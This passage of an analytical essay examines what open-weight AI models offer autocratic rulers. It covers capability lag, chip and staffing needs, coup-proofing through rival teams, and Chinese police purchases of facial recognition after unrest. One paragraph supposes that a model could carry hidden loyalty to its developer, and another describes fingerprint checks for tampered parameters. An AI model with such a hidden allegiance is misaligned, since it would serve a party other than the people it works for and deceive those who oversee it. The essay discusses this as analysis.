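The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best released models. On 3 December 2026 the leading one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score the best released models had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed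 models can both handle tasks that take less than eight hours.

A lag of a few months might do a ruler little harm if he values the machine mainly for its loyalty, except perhaps in computer security. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking and related skills. An enemy with a newer model might use it to break into the ruler's system.

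The ruler also needs chips. Tunguz notes that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes. One copy would need 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its parameters, and a national police force would need many copies.

A shortage of skilled staff may be a bigger problem. In the Pentagon's arrangement, Anthropic trained the model but could not access it afterwards, while the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version. A ruler with an open-weight model and few experts might have the same people retrain, test and run it. He would no longer have to trust a foreign company, but his chief engineer would have more power.

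A ruler could divide the work between rival teams. One team could keep a digital fingerprint of the AI's approved parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and check the working copy against it. But every legitimate update also changes the fingerprint, so someone still has to judge whether each update is safe. Dividing the work takes people away from the main task, as other forms of coup-proofing do, and a small country may not have enough experts for two good teams.

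A ruler can have a model's parameters without knowing what the developer put into them. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that a strict definition of open source requires. The ruler's engineers could test such a model for hidden loyalty to its developer, but they could not check how the developer had trained it.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

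Chinese police forces can buy facial recognition from thousands of domestic firms. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police purchases with 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It found police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases.

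It was harder to test whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day. Weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest where police had a stock of facial recognition one standard deviation larger. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better local government. However, police did not acquire the technology at random, and the main estimate is fairly imprecise.

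Although the study concerns crowds rather than coups, smaller crowds could still help protect a ruler from his generals, as Bashir's fall suggests. But McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that if AI weakened a lasting rebellion, it could also remove one of a general's reasons for staying loyal.

The findings also bear on how far a ruler can trust domestic suppliers. Firms that won a first police contract after unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later than they otherwise would have, and they were three times as likely to start exporting. Such contracts give a firm a reason to want the regime to last. But the new software included commercial products, and a firm with private and foreign customers has less to lose if the regime falls.

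### Has AI changed whom rulers appoint?

The closest evidence comes from the same study. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs instead of patrols. Beraja and colleagues think the technology replaced patrol officers but increased the need for people who could analyse its results. These were ordinary recruits, whose loyalty nobody measured, so this does not show whether AI affects the choice of a security chief.

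AI could make a ruler more or less willing to put competence ahead of loyalty when he appoints a security chief. A ruler who used AI to watch his chief might risk appointing an abler one. If the chief could rely on AI for most of his thinking, the ruler might prefer a loyal but mediocre one. Researchers could test this by comparing the police chiefs that Chinese prefectures appointed before and after the prefectures bought AI systems, but no such study seems to exist. They would also need to find out who ran the systems, because a ruler might appoint a mediocre police chief and have a skilled engineer do most of the work.
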